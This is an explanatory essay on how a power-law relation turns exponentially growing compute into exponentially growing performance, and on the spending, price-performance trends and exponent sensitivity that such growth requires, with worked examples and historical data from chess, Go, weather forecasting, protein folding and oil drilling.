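# How exponential growth in compute becomes exponential growth in performance, and what it costs

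## How a power law turns growing compute into growing performance

Many computer systems perform better with more computation. A chess program plays better when it examines more positions before each move. A weather model makes smaller errors when it divides the atmosphere into smaller cells, and a language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots, predicts text more accurately after a larger training run. Researchers call the amount of computation "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They measure hardware's capacity in operations per second.

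In many of these fields, compute has grown exponentially, multiplying by roughly the same factor each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adopts an estimate of about 4.1 for the yearly factor for notable AI models. How fast performance rises, and what it costs to keep it rising, depend on how performance relates to compute, how fast compute grows and how fast compute gets cheaper. A power law is the simplest relation under which exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in performance, and working out its consequences takes little more than school algebra.

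### From the growth rate of compute to the growth rate of performance

If compute quadruples every year, one unit becomes 4, then 16, then 64. The general formula is

C = C0·e^(g_C·t)

where C0 is the compute at the start, t is the time in years and e is the number 2.718. The growth rate g_C is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of C. (The natural logarithm, ln, undoes the exponential: ln(e^x) = x.) For yearly quadrupling, g_C = ln 4, or about 1.39. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, here 0.69/1.39, which is half a year.

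A power law connects performance P to compute:

P = k·C^α

The constant k sets the scale and α is the exponent. Multiplying compute by any factor m multiplies performance by m^α, whatever the starting point. If α = 0.5, performance grows as the square root of compute, so four times the compute gives twice the performance. One per cent more compute raises performance by about α per cent, and economists call α the elasticity.

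Now put the growing compute into the power law:

P = k·(C0·e^(g_C·t))^α = k·C0^α·e^(α·g_C·t)

The factor k·C0^α is the performance at the start. Everything that changes with time sits in the last factor, which is again an exponential, with the growth rate

g_P = α·g_C

Performance therefore takes 1/α times as long to double as compute does. Because ln P = ln k + α·ln C, the growth rate of performance is α times that of compute at every moment, even when growth is uneven. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of performance.

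How fast performance grows depends heavily on the exponent α. If compute quadruples every year, performance doubles every year with α = 0.5 (4^0.5 = 2). With α = 0.05, it rises by about 7% a year (4^0.05 ≈ 1.07) and takes ten years to double. The exponent multiplies the exponential growth rate (the logarithm of the yearly growth factor), not the yearly percentage increase. With α = 0.5, a 300% rise in compute therefore produces a 100% rise in performance, not 150%.

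The law also runs backwards. To double performance, compute must rise by a factor m for which m^α = 2, so

m = 2^(1/α)

For α = 0.5, that is a factor of 4. For α = 0.05, it is 2^20, or about a million, which is exactly how much compute grows in ten years if it quadruples every year. When α is small, this factor is also very sensitive to measurement errors. It would be about 100,000 for α = 0.06 and 34 million for α = 0.04.

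### Diminishing returns and exponential growth together

When α is below 1, each additional unit of compute adds less performance than the one before. Performance can still grow exponentially if compute does, as the figures for α = 0.5 show.

| Year | Compute | Performance | Gain in the year | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
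| 3 | 64 | 8 | 4 | 0.08 |

Each added unit of compute improves performance half as much as a unit added the year before. But four times as many units are added each year (3, then 12, then 48), so the yearly gain in performance doubles.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, make the same argument in economic terms. Their condition for growth to outweigh diminishing returns is e^(v·γ) > 1, where v is the growth rate of computing power and γ is the exponent. Any positive growth rate and positive exponent satisfy it. With a small exponent, growth is still exponential but slow, and the exponents they measured, in fields from weather forecasting to oil drilling, lie between 0.02 and 0.11.

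The reasons that returns diminish as a power law probably differ from field to field. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes one mechanism with a mathematical model, in which an AI system generates candidate discoveries, checks them, keeps the valid ones and retrains on them. The model ranks discoveries from easiest to hardest and assumes that the chance of making each one falls as a power of its rank. The system then spends more and more of its effort repeating discoveries it has already made. If the chance falls with the square of the rank, the number of distinct discoveries grows as the square root of compute, a power law with α = 0.5. This result holds only while a fixed share of the candidates is valid and passes the check.

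### Other inputs and other laws

Exponential growth in performance needs both a power law and exponentially growing compute. Suppose the power law holds with α = 0.5, but an organisation starts with 1 unit of compute and adds 1 more each year. Performance rises by 41% in the first year, when compute doubles, but by only 5% in the tenth, when compute goes from 10 units to 11. Performance keeps improving, but its growth rate falls towards zero because the growth rate of compute does.

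Or suppose that compute grows exponentially and performance follows a logarithmic law, P = a + b·ln C. Then

P = a + b·ln C0 + b·g_C·t

and performance climbs in a straight line, by b·g_C a year. Game search shows how such a law can arise. As Thompson and colleagues illustrate, if each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Ten times the compute buys one more move of foresight, however far ahead the program already looks.

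A power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithmic law. C^α equals e^(α·ln C), which is close to 1 + α·ln C when α·ln C is well below 1. For α = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute raises performance by 26% under the power law and by 23% under the logarithmic approximation, a difference that noisy data would easily hide. The two diverge noticeably over many more orders of magnitude.

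A law with a ceiling behaves differently again. Let P_max be the best possible score and let the shortfall shrink as a power of compute:

P = P_max − B·C^(−α)

With exponentially growing compute, the shortfall shrinks exponentially at the rate α·g_C. A system that starts 20 points below a perfect score, with α = 0.5 and compute quadrupling yearly, will be 10 points short after a year, then 5, then 2.5. Halving the shortfall takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, the same factor as in the rule for doubling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that, under the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15, and to a little over three years if compute quadruples yearly.

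The long-run advantage of a bigger budget also depends on the law relating performance to compute. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer who spends exponentially more on compute with one on a fixed budget, whose effective compute grows only because hardware and methods improve. If performance has a ceiling, the performance gap between them eventually vanishes. Under a logarithmic law, the gap widens by the same amount every year, and under a power law, it widens exponentially.

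Early data may not show which law growth follows. An S-shaped curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off, and its early part is almost exactly exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted such a curve to measurements of AI capability that others had read as exponential growth. In the fitted curve, the steepest point had already passed. They presented this result as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile and made no forecast of their own.

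### The unit of performance

So far the unit of performance has been a given. It is in fact a choice, and the choice can change the law.

If performance follows the logarithmic law P = a + b·ln C, where C is compute, then the new measure Q = e^P follows a power law with exponent b: Q = e^a·C^b. Changing the measure doesn't change the machine, the compute or the results.

In chess, for example, players are rated on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Elo is a logarithmic scale of Bradley–Terry strength, which is defined so that, if there are no draws, a player of strength s beats one of strength r with probability s/(s + r). A rating that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in strength, as Fogelson and colleagues point out. According to a passage that Thompson and colleagues quote, the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine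 that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed. This is a logarithmic law in Elo points, but because 200 points multiply strength by √10, it is a power law in strength with α = 0.5. The share of games won against a fixed opponent follows a law with a ceiling of 100%.

The exponent, too, depends on the unit. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines the results of many AI tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines capability as the exponential of that index and uses Epoch's work to derive an elasticity, or exponent, of about 6.5 for training compute. Quadrupling compute then adds 9 points to the index and multiplies capability by 4^6.5, or roughly 8,000. If Epoch had made each index point twice as large, the exponent would be 3.25 and the factor about 90, so an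 exponent means little unless we know how much a doubling of the measured quantity is worth to someone.

Sometimes the more useful unit can be derived clearly. Suppose a task consists of n steps, and a system fails at each step with a small probability ε, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to one half gives n ≈ 0.69/ε. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% looks like a small gain on a measure near its ceiling, but it doubles the length of task the system has an even chance of completing, from 69 steps to 138. If ε falls as a power of compute, the feasible length rises as a power of compute with the same exponent.

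Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who care about different units. The first has to check the AI's code at fixed intervals anyway and cares about accuracy within an interval, which cannot exceed 100%. The second wants to hand over the longest task the AI can manage at a tolerable error rate. Given the same models, only the second engineer keeps gaining from more compute.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, measured performance by economic value. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would follow a power law in resources; Altman's wording implies faster growth. The algebra is sound, but whether value behaves this way is a question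 about the economy that a change of scale cannot answer.

### What two matching trends can prove

Suppose the unit is settled, and compute and performance have both grown exponentially for twenty years. Plotting one against the other on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, as a power law would, but this is not evidence that compute caused the improvement.

Take any two quantities that grow exponentially, X = X0·e^(a·t) and Y = Y0·e^(b·t). Solve the first equation for time, t = ln(X/X0)/a, and insert the result in the second:

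Y = Y0·(X/X0)^(b/a)

If X grows exponentially at rate a and Y at rate b, then Y follows an exact power law in X with exponent b/a, even if the two are unrelated. For example, the balance of a savings account that pays 7% interest follows a power law in AI compute, with an exponent of about 0.05.

Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, the cost of a product falls as a power of the number of units made so far. Under a generalised Moore's law, it falls exponentially with time, regardless of production. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies and found that they forecast costs almost equally well, because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in nearly every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues,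 2017) describes the two laws as "observationally equivalent" when that growth is perfectly steady. Only fluctuations in the growth of production can distinguish them. By the same reasoning, the more steadily compute grows, the less its trend reveals about whether compute caused the gains in performance.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when output rose and fell with the needs of the battlefield more than with the price of weapons. Output of one Ford armoured car climbed to 400 a month by September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, while the labour per vehicle kept falling. Using data that include more than 500 products, they attribute the fall in costs in roughly equal parts to accumulated production and to a general trend over time. Fitting a power law to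 peacetime figures could have led them to attribute the whole fall to production.

Compute poses the same difficulties. Better performance attracts money, and money buys more compute, so causation can run in both directions. Methods also improve over the same years. A partial remedy is to compare changes from one observation to the next instead of levels, to see whether performance jumped when compute did. When Thompson and colleagues did this for chess, the share of variation in playing strength that compute accounts for fell from 88% to 3%. In Go it fell from 49% to 24%, but the relation remained clear. The check is harsh because it assumes programmers exploit new hardware at once, but the chess result shows that much of a close fit can come from two quantities following the same trend.

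Experiments are better evidence, and Thompson and colleagues rest their causal claim on them. For example, the American weather agency NOAA can let a one-hour forecast calculation run for two hours to see what a computer twice as fast would deliver. For language models, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had kept the training methods nearly constant. The length of task the models could handle rose approximately as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. Much of the data on task length was inferred from other tests. Two families are a small sample, but compute varied while release dates and training methods stayed mostly the same.

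### What a single input leaves out

In P = k·C^α the constant k stands for everything other than compute: algorithms, data and the labour of researchers and engineers. None of these has to stay constant. If k grows at the rate g_k, then

g_P = g_k + α·g_C

and dividing the growth rate of performance by that of compute no longer gives α. It gives α + g_k/g_C, which is too high whenever the other inputs are improving. Say that performance doubles yearly while compute quadruples, which suggests an exponent of 0.5. If better methods alone would have raised performance by 41% a year, the true exponent is 0.25, and doubling performance through compute alone takes 16 times as much of it instead of 4.

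Labour is perhaps the easiest of these inputs to set aside, at least in the older fields. Thompson and colleagues treat its growth as negligible compared with that of computing power, and note that NOAA's staff shrank from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. Data are harder to ignore. The Llama 3.1 models were all trained on the same text, so the larger ones used more compute but no more data. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the flattening in their results, and correcting for it improved the fit. An exponent measured while data and compute grew together may be too optimistic once data run short.

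The contribution of algorithms is the hardest to separate, because algorithms have improved in step with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) regresses capability on the logarithm of training compute and the year of release, but warns that the two are so closely correlated that it is hard to divide the credit between them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the progress usually credited to new algorithms may be a consequence of growing compute. In that case, g_k would fall if compute stopped growing, and the year-by-year trend in algorithms would be a poor guide to how much progress would remain.

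## From compute to budgets: how prices set the spending a trend needs

Someone has to pay for the compute. If one dollar buys q units of it and an organisation spends S dollars a year, the organisation gets

C = q·S

The quantity q is the price-performance of compute, which rises when compute gets cheaper. S covers compute alone and leaves out salaries and data. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates, so

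g_C = g_q + g_S

Under a power law with exponent α, performance grows at the rate g_P only if compute grows at g_P/α. Putting this in place of g_C gives the growth in spending that a performance trend needs:

g_S = g_P/α − g_q

When growth is expressed as yearly factors, we divide the factors instead of subtracting the rates. If compute must quadruple every year and a dollar buys 49% more of it every year, spending must grow by a factor of 4/1.49, or 2.68, which is an increase of 168% a year. Subtracting the percentages (300% minus 49%) would give 251%, which is too high.

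Developers more often reveal enough to estimate a model's training compute than the chips and hours behind it, so Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated training costs from compute and hardware price-performance. From 2010 to 2022, training compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 5), and the price-performance of graphics chips grew by 0.12 (a factor of 1.3). The difference, 0.58, implies that costs grew 3.8-fold a year. Estimating the cost of each of 124 systems and fitting a trend gave a similar figure of 0.51, or 3.2-fold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) divides fivefold yearly growth in compute by 1.4-fold growth in hardware price-performance to get 3.57-fold growth in investment.

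The price of a chip is only one part of q. Epoch AI's estimate multiplies a chip's peak performance per dollar by the share of that peak it reaches in practice (assumed to be 35%) and by its working life (two years). A developer could double q by raising that share to 70%, but only once, because the share cannot exceed 100%. A one-time gain like this lowers all later spending by the same factor but doesn't change its growth rate.

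### Trends that need no extra money

Spending can stay constant if g_S is zero or less, which means

g_P ≤ α·g_q

With α = 0.5 and price-performance rising 49% a year, performance can grow by 22% a year (1.49^0.5 = 1.22) on the same budget. With α = 0.05, it can grow by only 2%. Any faster trend needs a budget that grows exponentially for as long as the trend lasts.

Better methods relax the condition. If they raise performance at the rate g_k without extra compute, the limit rises to g_k + α·g_q, and the required growth in spending falls to (g_P − g_k)/α − g_q. Because g_k is divided by α, a little progress in methods saves a lot of money when α is small.

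### What a yearly doubling costs

Suppose α = 0.5, methods don't change, and performance is to double every year. Compute must then quadruple every year. Spending starts at $1 billion, and the table shows spending in later years, in billions of dollars, for three price paths.

| Year | Compute needed | Price-performance up 49% a year | Flat prices | Prices up 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
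| 1 | 4 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 16 | 7.2 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 64 | 19 | 64 | 141 |
| 4 | 256 | 52 | 256 | 731 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 139 | 1,024 | 3,802 |

The 49% is Epoch AI's estimate of the average yearly gain for AI chips since 2023. Even at that pace, the fifth year costs about 1.7 times as much as all the earlier years together. After five years, a dollar buys 7.3 times as much compute, but the trend needs 1,024 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper compute accounts for 29% of the growth and higher spending accounts for the other 71%.

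With flat prices, spending has to grow as fast as compute, 4-fold a year, and passes $1 trillion in the fifth year. If prices rise by 30% a year, spending has to grow by a factor of 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 a year and reaches $3.8 trillion in the fifth year. Rising prices are plausible. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, warned that the price of computation might go up because demand was outpacing supply, and noted that shortages had already pushed graphics chips to two or three times their retail price. A buyer large enough to cause such a shortage raises the price of its own compute by spending more.

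These amounts are in constant dollars because Epoch AI adjusts for inflation. Without that adjustment, its figure is 45% rather than 49%, and the fifth bill in that column is $160 billion.

### When price-performance stops growing exponentially

Technology can improve steadily without improving exponentially. Suppose q rises each year by 0.49 times its starting value. In the first year, this matches exponential growth of 49% a year.

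| Year | Compute per dollar | Rise in the year | Spending ($ billion) | Growth factor of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.49 | 49% | 2.7 | 2.68 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 33% | 8.1 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.47 | 25% | 26 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 20% | 86 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 3.45 | 17% | 297 | 3.43 |

The same step is a smaller and smaller proportion of what a dollar already buys. In continuous terms, if q = q0·(1 + a·t), then

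g_q = a/(1 + a·t)

which falls towards zero. The required growth in spending therefore climbs towards the whole of g_C, here a factor of 4 a year, as if prices were flat. The fifth year costs $297 billion instead of $139 billion. By the tenth year, the bill is nine times what exponential improvement would have made it. Faster curves only delay this: if q grows as the square or the cube of time, g_q is 2/t or 3/t and still fades.

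The difference is hard to notice early. After two years, a dollar buys 1.98 units on the straight path and 2.22 on the exponential one, a gap of 12%, which a chip shortage or a new product generation could easily hide.

A floor under prices has a similar effect at first and a worse one in the long run. Suppose chips make up 80% of the starting cost of compute, and their cost per unit of compute falls exponentially at the same pace as before. The other 20% is buildings, cooling and power, whose cost per unit never falls. A dollar can then never buy more than five times as much compute as it did at the start, however cheap chips become. After five years the required spending is $316 billion, close to the straight-line case, and buildings, cooling and power have grown from a fifth of the bill to about two thirds. In the tenth year, spending has to rise 3.87-fold.

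Price declines can slow almost to a stop. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the semiconductor economist Kenneth Flamm (2018) uses the official US price index for microprocessors, which fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s, by 10.8% a year from 2007 to 2011, and by 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. If the yearly doubling in the example had depended on these processors, spending would have had to grow 2-fold a year at first, then 3.6-fold, and then 3.9-fold. Korean export prices for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then stayed roughly flat until 2016.

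Part of the reason was manufacturing. For decades, each new generation of chip-making equipment had put more transistors on a chip at a lower cost per transistor. According to Flamm, companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that this cost rose at the 20/22-nanometre generation, introduced around 2012. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* also reports that the decline ended at the previous generation, 28 nanometres.

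Flamm is somewhat cautious about the microprocessor index, since Intel's prices may have followed market conditions as well as costs. And a floor under the price of one component need not be a floor under q. AI chips have improved quickly since then even though transistors have not become much cheaper. One way around the problem, described by Lohn and Musser, is to build chips that calculate with less precise numbers, which many AI systems tolerate. But precision can only be reduced so much before the systems get worse, and Lohn and Musser thought in 2022 that the practical limits were near.

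### How long the money lasts

No budget can grow exponentially forever. If spending starts at S_0 and grows at the rate g_C − g_q, it equals S_0·e^((g_C − g_q)·t) after t years. Setting this equal to the most that anyone will pay, S_max, and solving for time gives

T = ln(S_max/S_0)/(g_C − g_q)

The formula applies when compute grows faster than price-performance; otherwise the limit is never reached. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, made an early calculation of this kind for AI experiments.

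Suppose the spending limit in the example is $1 trillion, a thousand times the starting budget. The trend can then run for 7.0 years if price-performance rises 49% a year, 5.0 years if prices stay flat and 4.2 years if prices rise 30% a year. If price-performance rises in a straight line, the trend can run for 6.0 years.

How long the trend can last depends on the logarithm of the spending limit, so even a large error in the limit changes the answer little. If society turned out to be willing to pay $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the trend would last only 2.3 years longer. The growth rates of compute and of compute per dollar matter more, and which of them matters most depends on the gap between them. Lohn and Musser extrapolated a trend in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months, about 11-fold growth a year, until a single training run would cost as much as the whole US economy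 produces in a year. With flat prices, this would have happened in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, as under Moore's law at its historical best, the date would move to May 2027, still less than a year later than with flat prices.

Their limit grew 3% a year, in line with the economy. If the limit grows at rate g_Y, the denominator becomes g_C − g_q − g_Y. In the example, 3% growth extends the trend from 7.0 years to 7.2.

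In practice, S_max is a judgement about returns, and it can change quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that AI companies may cut investment sharply if the revenue doesn't come, and training compute could then no longer grow fivefold a year. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models how much a developer should spend to maximise profit. In that model, exponentially growing spending can be profitable as long as hardware or methods also improve exponentially and data don't run short. If hardware stops improving, fivefold yearly growth in training spending is more than would maximise profit, even under the model's most permissive assumption.

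Spending may also slow well before it reaches a limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will want returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, and that larger expansions take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, while building a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. The formula for T assumes that spending grows at full speed until the end, so it gives the longest a trend can last.

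### Growth on a fixed budget

Once spending stops growing, g_S is zero and compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper. Performance then grows at the rate

g_P = α·g_q

In the example, performance growth drops from 100% a year to 22%, and the doubling time rises from one year to three and a half. Performance still improves exponentially, but with 29% as many doublings per year, because falling prices accounted for 29% of the earlier growth in compute.

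Nesov (2025) works through the same change for AI training in *Slowdown After 2028*. Nesov estimates that the computing capacity of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year and would be about 2,000 times greater in 2028 than in 2022. If funding then stops rising, growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which price-performance improves. Another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050, instead of six.

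Budgets would probably not stay perfectly flat for so long. If they rose by 10% a year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54 a year. Nesov used similar reasoning in the discussion under the post to move the date to about 2045. Another participant suggested that chip makers' profit margins would collapse in a slowdown, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov replied that this could cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%, and only once, which would save 2.8 years.

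A more serious objection in the same discussion was that price-performance may stop growing if chip sales do, because chip makers pay for research out of sales. Nesov answered that price-performance had risen for decades through many changes in what drove it, and that the recent surge in AI spending had not yet visibly sped it up. Sales of phones and other devices could also pay for some of the research.

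Wright's law makes the objection precise. If unit costs fall as a power b of cumulative production, and cumulative production grows at the rate r, costs fall at the rate b·r, where r depends on spending. Suppose the whole industry's purchases grow as fast as the budget in the example, so that cumulative production also quadruples every year. A 49% yearly gain in price-performance then corresponds to b = ln 1.49/ln 4, or 0.29.

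Now hold the industry's spending constant. Let X be all the computing capacity produced so far. The yearly addition to X is q·S, and q is proportional to X^b, so

dX/dt ∝ X^b

In the solution, X^(1−b) rises linearly with time. Price-performance therefore grows only as a power of time, with exponent b/(1 − b), or about 0.4, which makes it another of the fading curves. Over the first five years of the frozen budget, the compute a dollar buys about doubles, instead of growing 7.3-fold as it would on the exponential trend, and performance rises by 43% instead of 171%. If Wright's law is the whole explanation for cheaper compute, no constant budget can sustain exponential growth in performance.

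Experience probably doesn't fully explain falling costs. Lafond and colleagues cite research on fields in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. In the example, the two assumptions, that prices fall with time alone and that they fall with production alone, give a range of 43% to 171% over five years on a flat budget.

Without gains in efficiency, a fixed budget buys the same compute every year, so a project can use more only by running longer. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) compares this case with one in which efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Lu treats the budget as a constant supply of electrical power and measures performance by how far a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, exceeds the lowest attainable loss. This excess is inversely proportional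 to accumulated compute raised to the power 0.063. If efficiency never improves, accumulated compute grows linearly, and Lu's formula gives a 14% reduction in the excess after ten years, compared with 25% if efficiency doubles every two years.

### Small errors in the exponent

Every figure in the example depends on α being exactly 0.5. In the budget equation, α divides g_P and the result compounds over the years, so small errors in α become large errors in the budget. The next table changes only α, keeping the yearly doubling of performance and the 49% gain in price-performance.

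| α | Growth factor of compute | Growth factor of spending | Spending in year 5 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 789 |
| 0.45 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 301 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 139 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 74 |
| 0.60 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 44 |

If the exponent is 10% lower than expected, the fifth year's bill more than doubles. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in price-performance is 36% to 66% a year, and across that whole range the bill varies only between $81 billion and $220 billion.

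The effect of an error in α depends on its size relative to α. Measuring 0.50 when the true value is 0.49 changes the fifth year's bill by about 15%. The same error of 0.01 matters far more when α is small. For example, a trend in which performance rises by only about 7% a year needs the same fourfold growth in compute if α = 0.05, and the same $139 billion in the fifth year. If α is really 0.04, the bill is $789 billion.

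If a measured exponent includes the effect of improving methods, the budget also depends on whether those methods keep improving. Suppose the apparent 0.5 is, as in the earlier example, a true exponent of 0.25 plus the effect of better methods. While the methods keep improving at the same pace, compute still has to quadruple each year and spending still grows 2.7-fold. If they stop improving, compute has to grow 16-fold a year to keep performance doubling annually, and spending has to grow almost 11-fold.

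## Chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil drilling

The budget examples used an assumed exponent. Thompson and colleagues estimated exponents from the historical record in computer chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil drilling. For each field they fitted a logarithmic law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance, and a power law.

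| Field and measure | Observations | Gain per tenfold compute | Exponent of power law | Yearly growth of compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 0.05 | 38% | 88% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 0.05 | 95% | 49% |
| Weather, error three days ahead | 22 | 0.33 °F less | 0.04 | 51% | 94% |
| Protein folding, match to true shape (0–100) | 5 | 6.7 points | 0.04 | 145% | 87% |
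| Oil, BP's drilling success rate | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.11 | 70% | 85% |

The last column shows the share of the variation in performance that the logarithmic law accounts for. For weather forecasts four to seven days ahead, that share is 73% to 92%, and the exponents are 0.02 to 0.03.

The quality of the data varies a lot. The chess records run from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program played full games on an IBM mainframe, to 2019, with compute measured in positions examined per second. Thompson and colleagues estimated this rate when a source gave only the search depth or the processor's speed. For Go, where the compute data start in 1990, they inferred most ratings from the opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, but took the ratings of the best programs from their developers. The weather data come from NOAA, whose average error in predicting temperatures three days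 ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

Protein folding, the prediction of a protein's three-dimensional shape, has the thinnest evidence. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from a regular prediction contest and could extract compute figures for only five systems. One of the five, for the first version of AlphaFold, is a guess that it used four times the compute of another program. The estimate that compute grew 145% a year has a standard error larger than the underlying coefficient, so the data are consistent with no growth at all.

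Oil firms send seismic waves into the ground and compute a map of the rock from the echoes. The oil result rests only on BP's exploratory offshore wells. The plan was to study four firms, but two had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. Firms drill the easy sites first, and with unchanged compute BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year. Compute growing 70% a year offsets only about 10 of those points. BP's compute grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase adds up to 228 percentage points. That total is possible only because the fitted success rate, with the downward trend removed, can exceed 100%, so the fit isn't a law for the share of wells that find oil.

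### Checking the arithmetic

Chess programs gain 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. If their compute grows 38% a year, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase on a log scale (log10 1.38 = 0.14), they should gain 34 points a year. The observed average is 37.6. The same calculation predicts that the error in three-day temperature forecasts falls by 0.06 °F a year, which matches the actual fall from 5.8 to 3.0 °F over 45 years. In Go, it predicts 71 points a year against an observed 84, although the 84 includes programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

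Any two steady trends would produce this agreement, so it is weak evidence that compute caused the gains. For chess, the ratio of the trends is 37.6/0.14, or 269 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would be close to the fitted 242 whatever the cause.

### Logarithm or power law?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that exponential growth in compute has brought only linear improvement in their five fields, which departs from economists' usual assumption that output is a power law in its inputs. Their own regressions allow a comparison of the two forms.

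| Field | Variation explained, logarithmic law | Variation explained, power law |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 80% |
| Go | 49% | 63% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 94% | 92% |
| Weather, 4 days | 90% | 88% |
| Weather, 5 days | 92% | 89% |
| Weather, 6 days | 76% | 76% |
| Weather, 7 days | 73% | 73% |
| Protein folding | 87% | 88% |
| Oil (BP) | 85% | 78% |

The logarithm fits better in chess and oil drilling, and slightly better in the shorter weather forecasts. The power law fits clearly better in Go, perhaps partly because the top ratings there come from a different source. Elsewhere the two fit about equally well. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one column concerns variation in the score and the other concerns variation in its logarithm. These results only weakly support a general claim that progress is logarithmic.

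With exponents this small, the two forms are hard to tell apart. The next table puts compute into both of the fitted chess equations.

| Positions per second | Elo, logarithmic law | Elo, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078 | 1,175 |
| 10,000 | 2,046 | 1,862 |
| 100 million | 3,014 | 2,951 |
| 1 trillion | 3,982 | 4,677 |

The two curves differ by at most about 200 points between one and 100 million positions per second, which is roughly the range of the data. Individual programs are typically 180 points away from the logarithmic line. The curves differ clearly only in the last row, which is far beyond the data.

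The statistics don't settle whether a logarithmic law or a power law better describes weather forecasting, but common sense helps. Under the logarithmic law, nine more tenfold increases in compute would reduce the three-day error to zero, and further compute would make it negative, which is impossible. Under the power law, the error after those nine increases would still be about 1.4 °F. The logarithmic law must therefore fail at some point, but at 51% growth a year, nine tenfold increases take half a century.

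### From Elo points to odds of winning

Comparing the two forms has a deeper problem in chess and Go, because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent but not the prediction for any game. Under the logarithmic law, one per cent more compute always adds about one Elo point, which is 0.05% of a rating of 2,100 but 0.034% of a rating of 3,100. The 0.05 in the table therefore depends partly on where the scale starts. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, sets perfect play at zero, so every weaker player has a negative rating and a power law in Elo points is impossible.

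Odds of winning avoid the problem. Since a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, with a draw counted as half a win, a lead of D points means odds of

10^(D/400)

Tenfold compute adds 242 points in chess, so it multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400) = 10^0.605, or about 4. This is a power law:

odds ∝ C^0.605

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) derives that if a rating rises by c points per tenfold increase in compute, the exponent is c/400. For Go, the exponent is 246/400, or 0.615.

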